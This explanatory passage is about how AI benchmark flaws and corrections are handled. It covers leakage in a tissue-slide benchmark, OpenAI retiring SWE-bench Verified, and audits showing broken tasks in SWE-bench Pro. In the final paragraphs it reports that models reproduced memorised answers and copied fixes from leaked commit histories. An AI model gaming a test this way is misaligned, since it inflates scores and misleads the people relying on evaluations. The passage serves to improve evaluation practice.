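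The notice does not give the cause, the number of corrected images, the identifiers of the missing locations or any new scores. It does not report or suggest leakage. Someone who kept the first release can recover some of the missing information by comparing its location list and image checksums with those of the corrected release. But a reader of an older paper can't tell whether its results for Kenya would change. A list of the affected files and one retrained baseline would have supplied most of the missing information.

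Organisations that run a benchmark can record changes too. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI labels this programming benchmark "Flawed" and states that it runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. The page also says that Epoch significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so readers know to be careful when comparing scores from before and after that date.

### Corrections that others ignore

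Even a published repair may not reach the people who use the benchmark. WSI-VQA tests whether models can answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Its builders put no patient in both its training and test sets. But many other datasets use the same public archive of cancer cases, and later models trained on those. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that one such training set, WSI-Bench, includes every patient in the WSI-VQA test set.

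SlideChat's developers, whose model was one of those tested, had noticed that the benchmark overlapped with their training data. They removed some test cases and reported 60.1% accuracy on the rest. They did not explain their filter or give the score before filtering, so nobody could reproduce the repair or measure its effect.

According to Zhang and colleagues, five later models were still evaluated on the unfiltered test with no mention of the overlap. The exact count is uncertain, because they name only four models and their table takes the scores of two of these from the paper on a third, but the contaminated version clearly remained in use.

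How much the overlap raises scores is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested one published model on a related benchmark and found that, in four groups of questions, its accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 points higher for patients in its training data than for new patients. Each group had only 14 to 58 questions about new patients, so each gap is smaller than its standard error. The groups also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate samples would be.

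Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish the patient, slide and hospital identifiers, so that anyone can check a new training set against the test set. They also want builders to keep part of the test set private, and model developers to report accuracy separately for clean and overlapping cases. Publishing identifiers matters most for WSI-VQA, because its builders could not have known which datasets others would train on later.

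### Retiring a benchmark and checking its replacement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source Python projects by running each project's own tests on the fixes. The tests rejected some correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

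OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

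The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of the original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. Repairing the test files cannot remove such details from a model, which is a good argument for retiring the benchmark.

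The audit is biased because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had failed. This made it likely to find tests that reject correct fixes and to miss tests that accept wrong ones. The 59.4% rate therefore does not apply to the other 362 tasks. Deleting only the faulty tasks found this way would favour o3 and models that fail the same tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice less than five months later, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the new audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the flagged tasks as broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate group of engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Nobody examined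 the unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete fixes explain part of this, but the agents judged them the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers in only 9.4%.

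SWE-bench Pro also leaked solutions through an auxiliary input, the projects' commit histories. A commit history records every change to the code, and in these cases it included the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from these histories. Builders can prevent this by deleting all later changes from the copy of the project that the model receives, then checking that a search of the remaining files does not turn up the fix.
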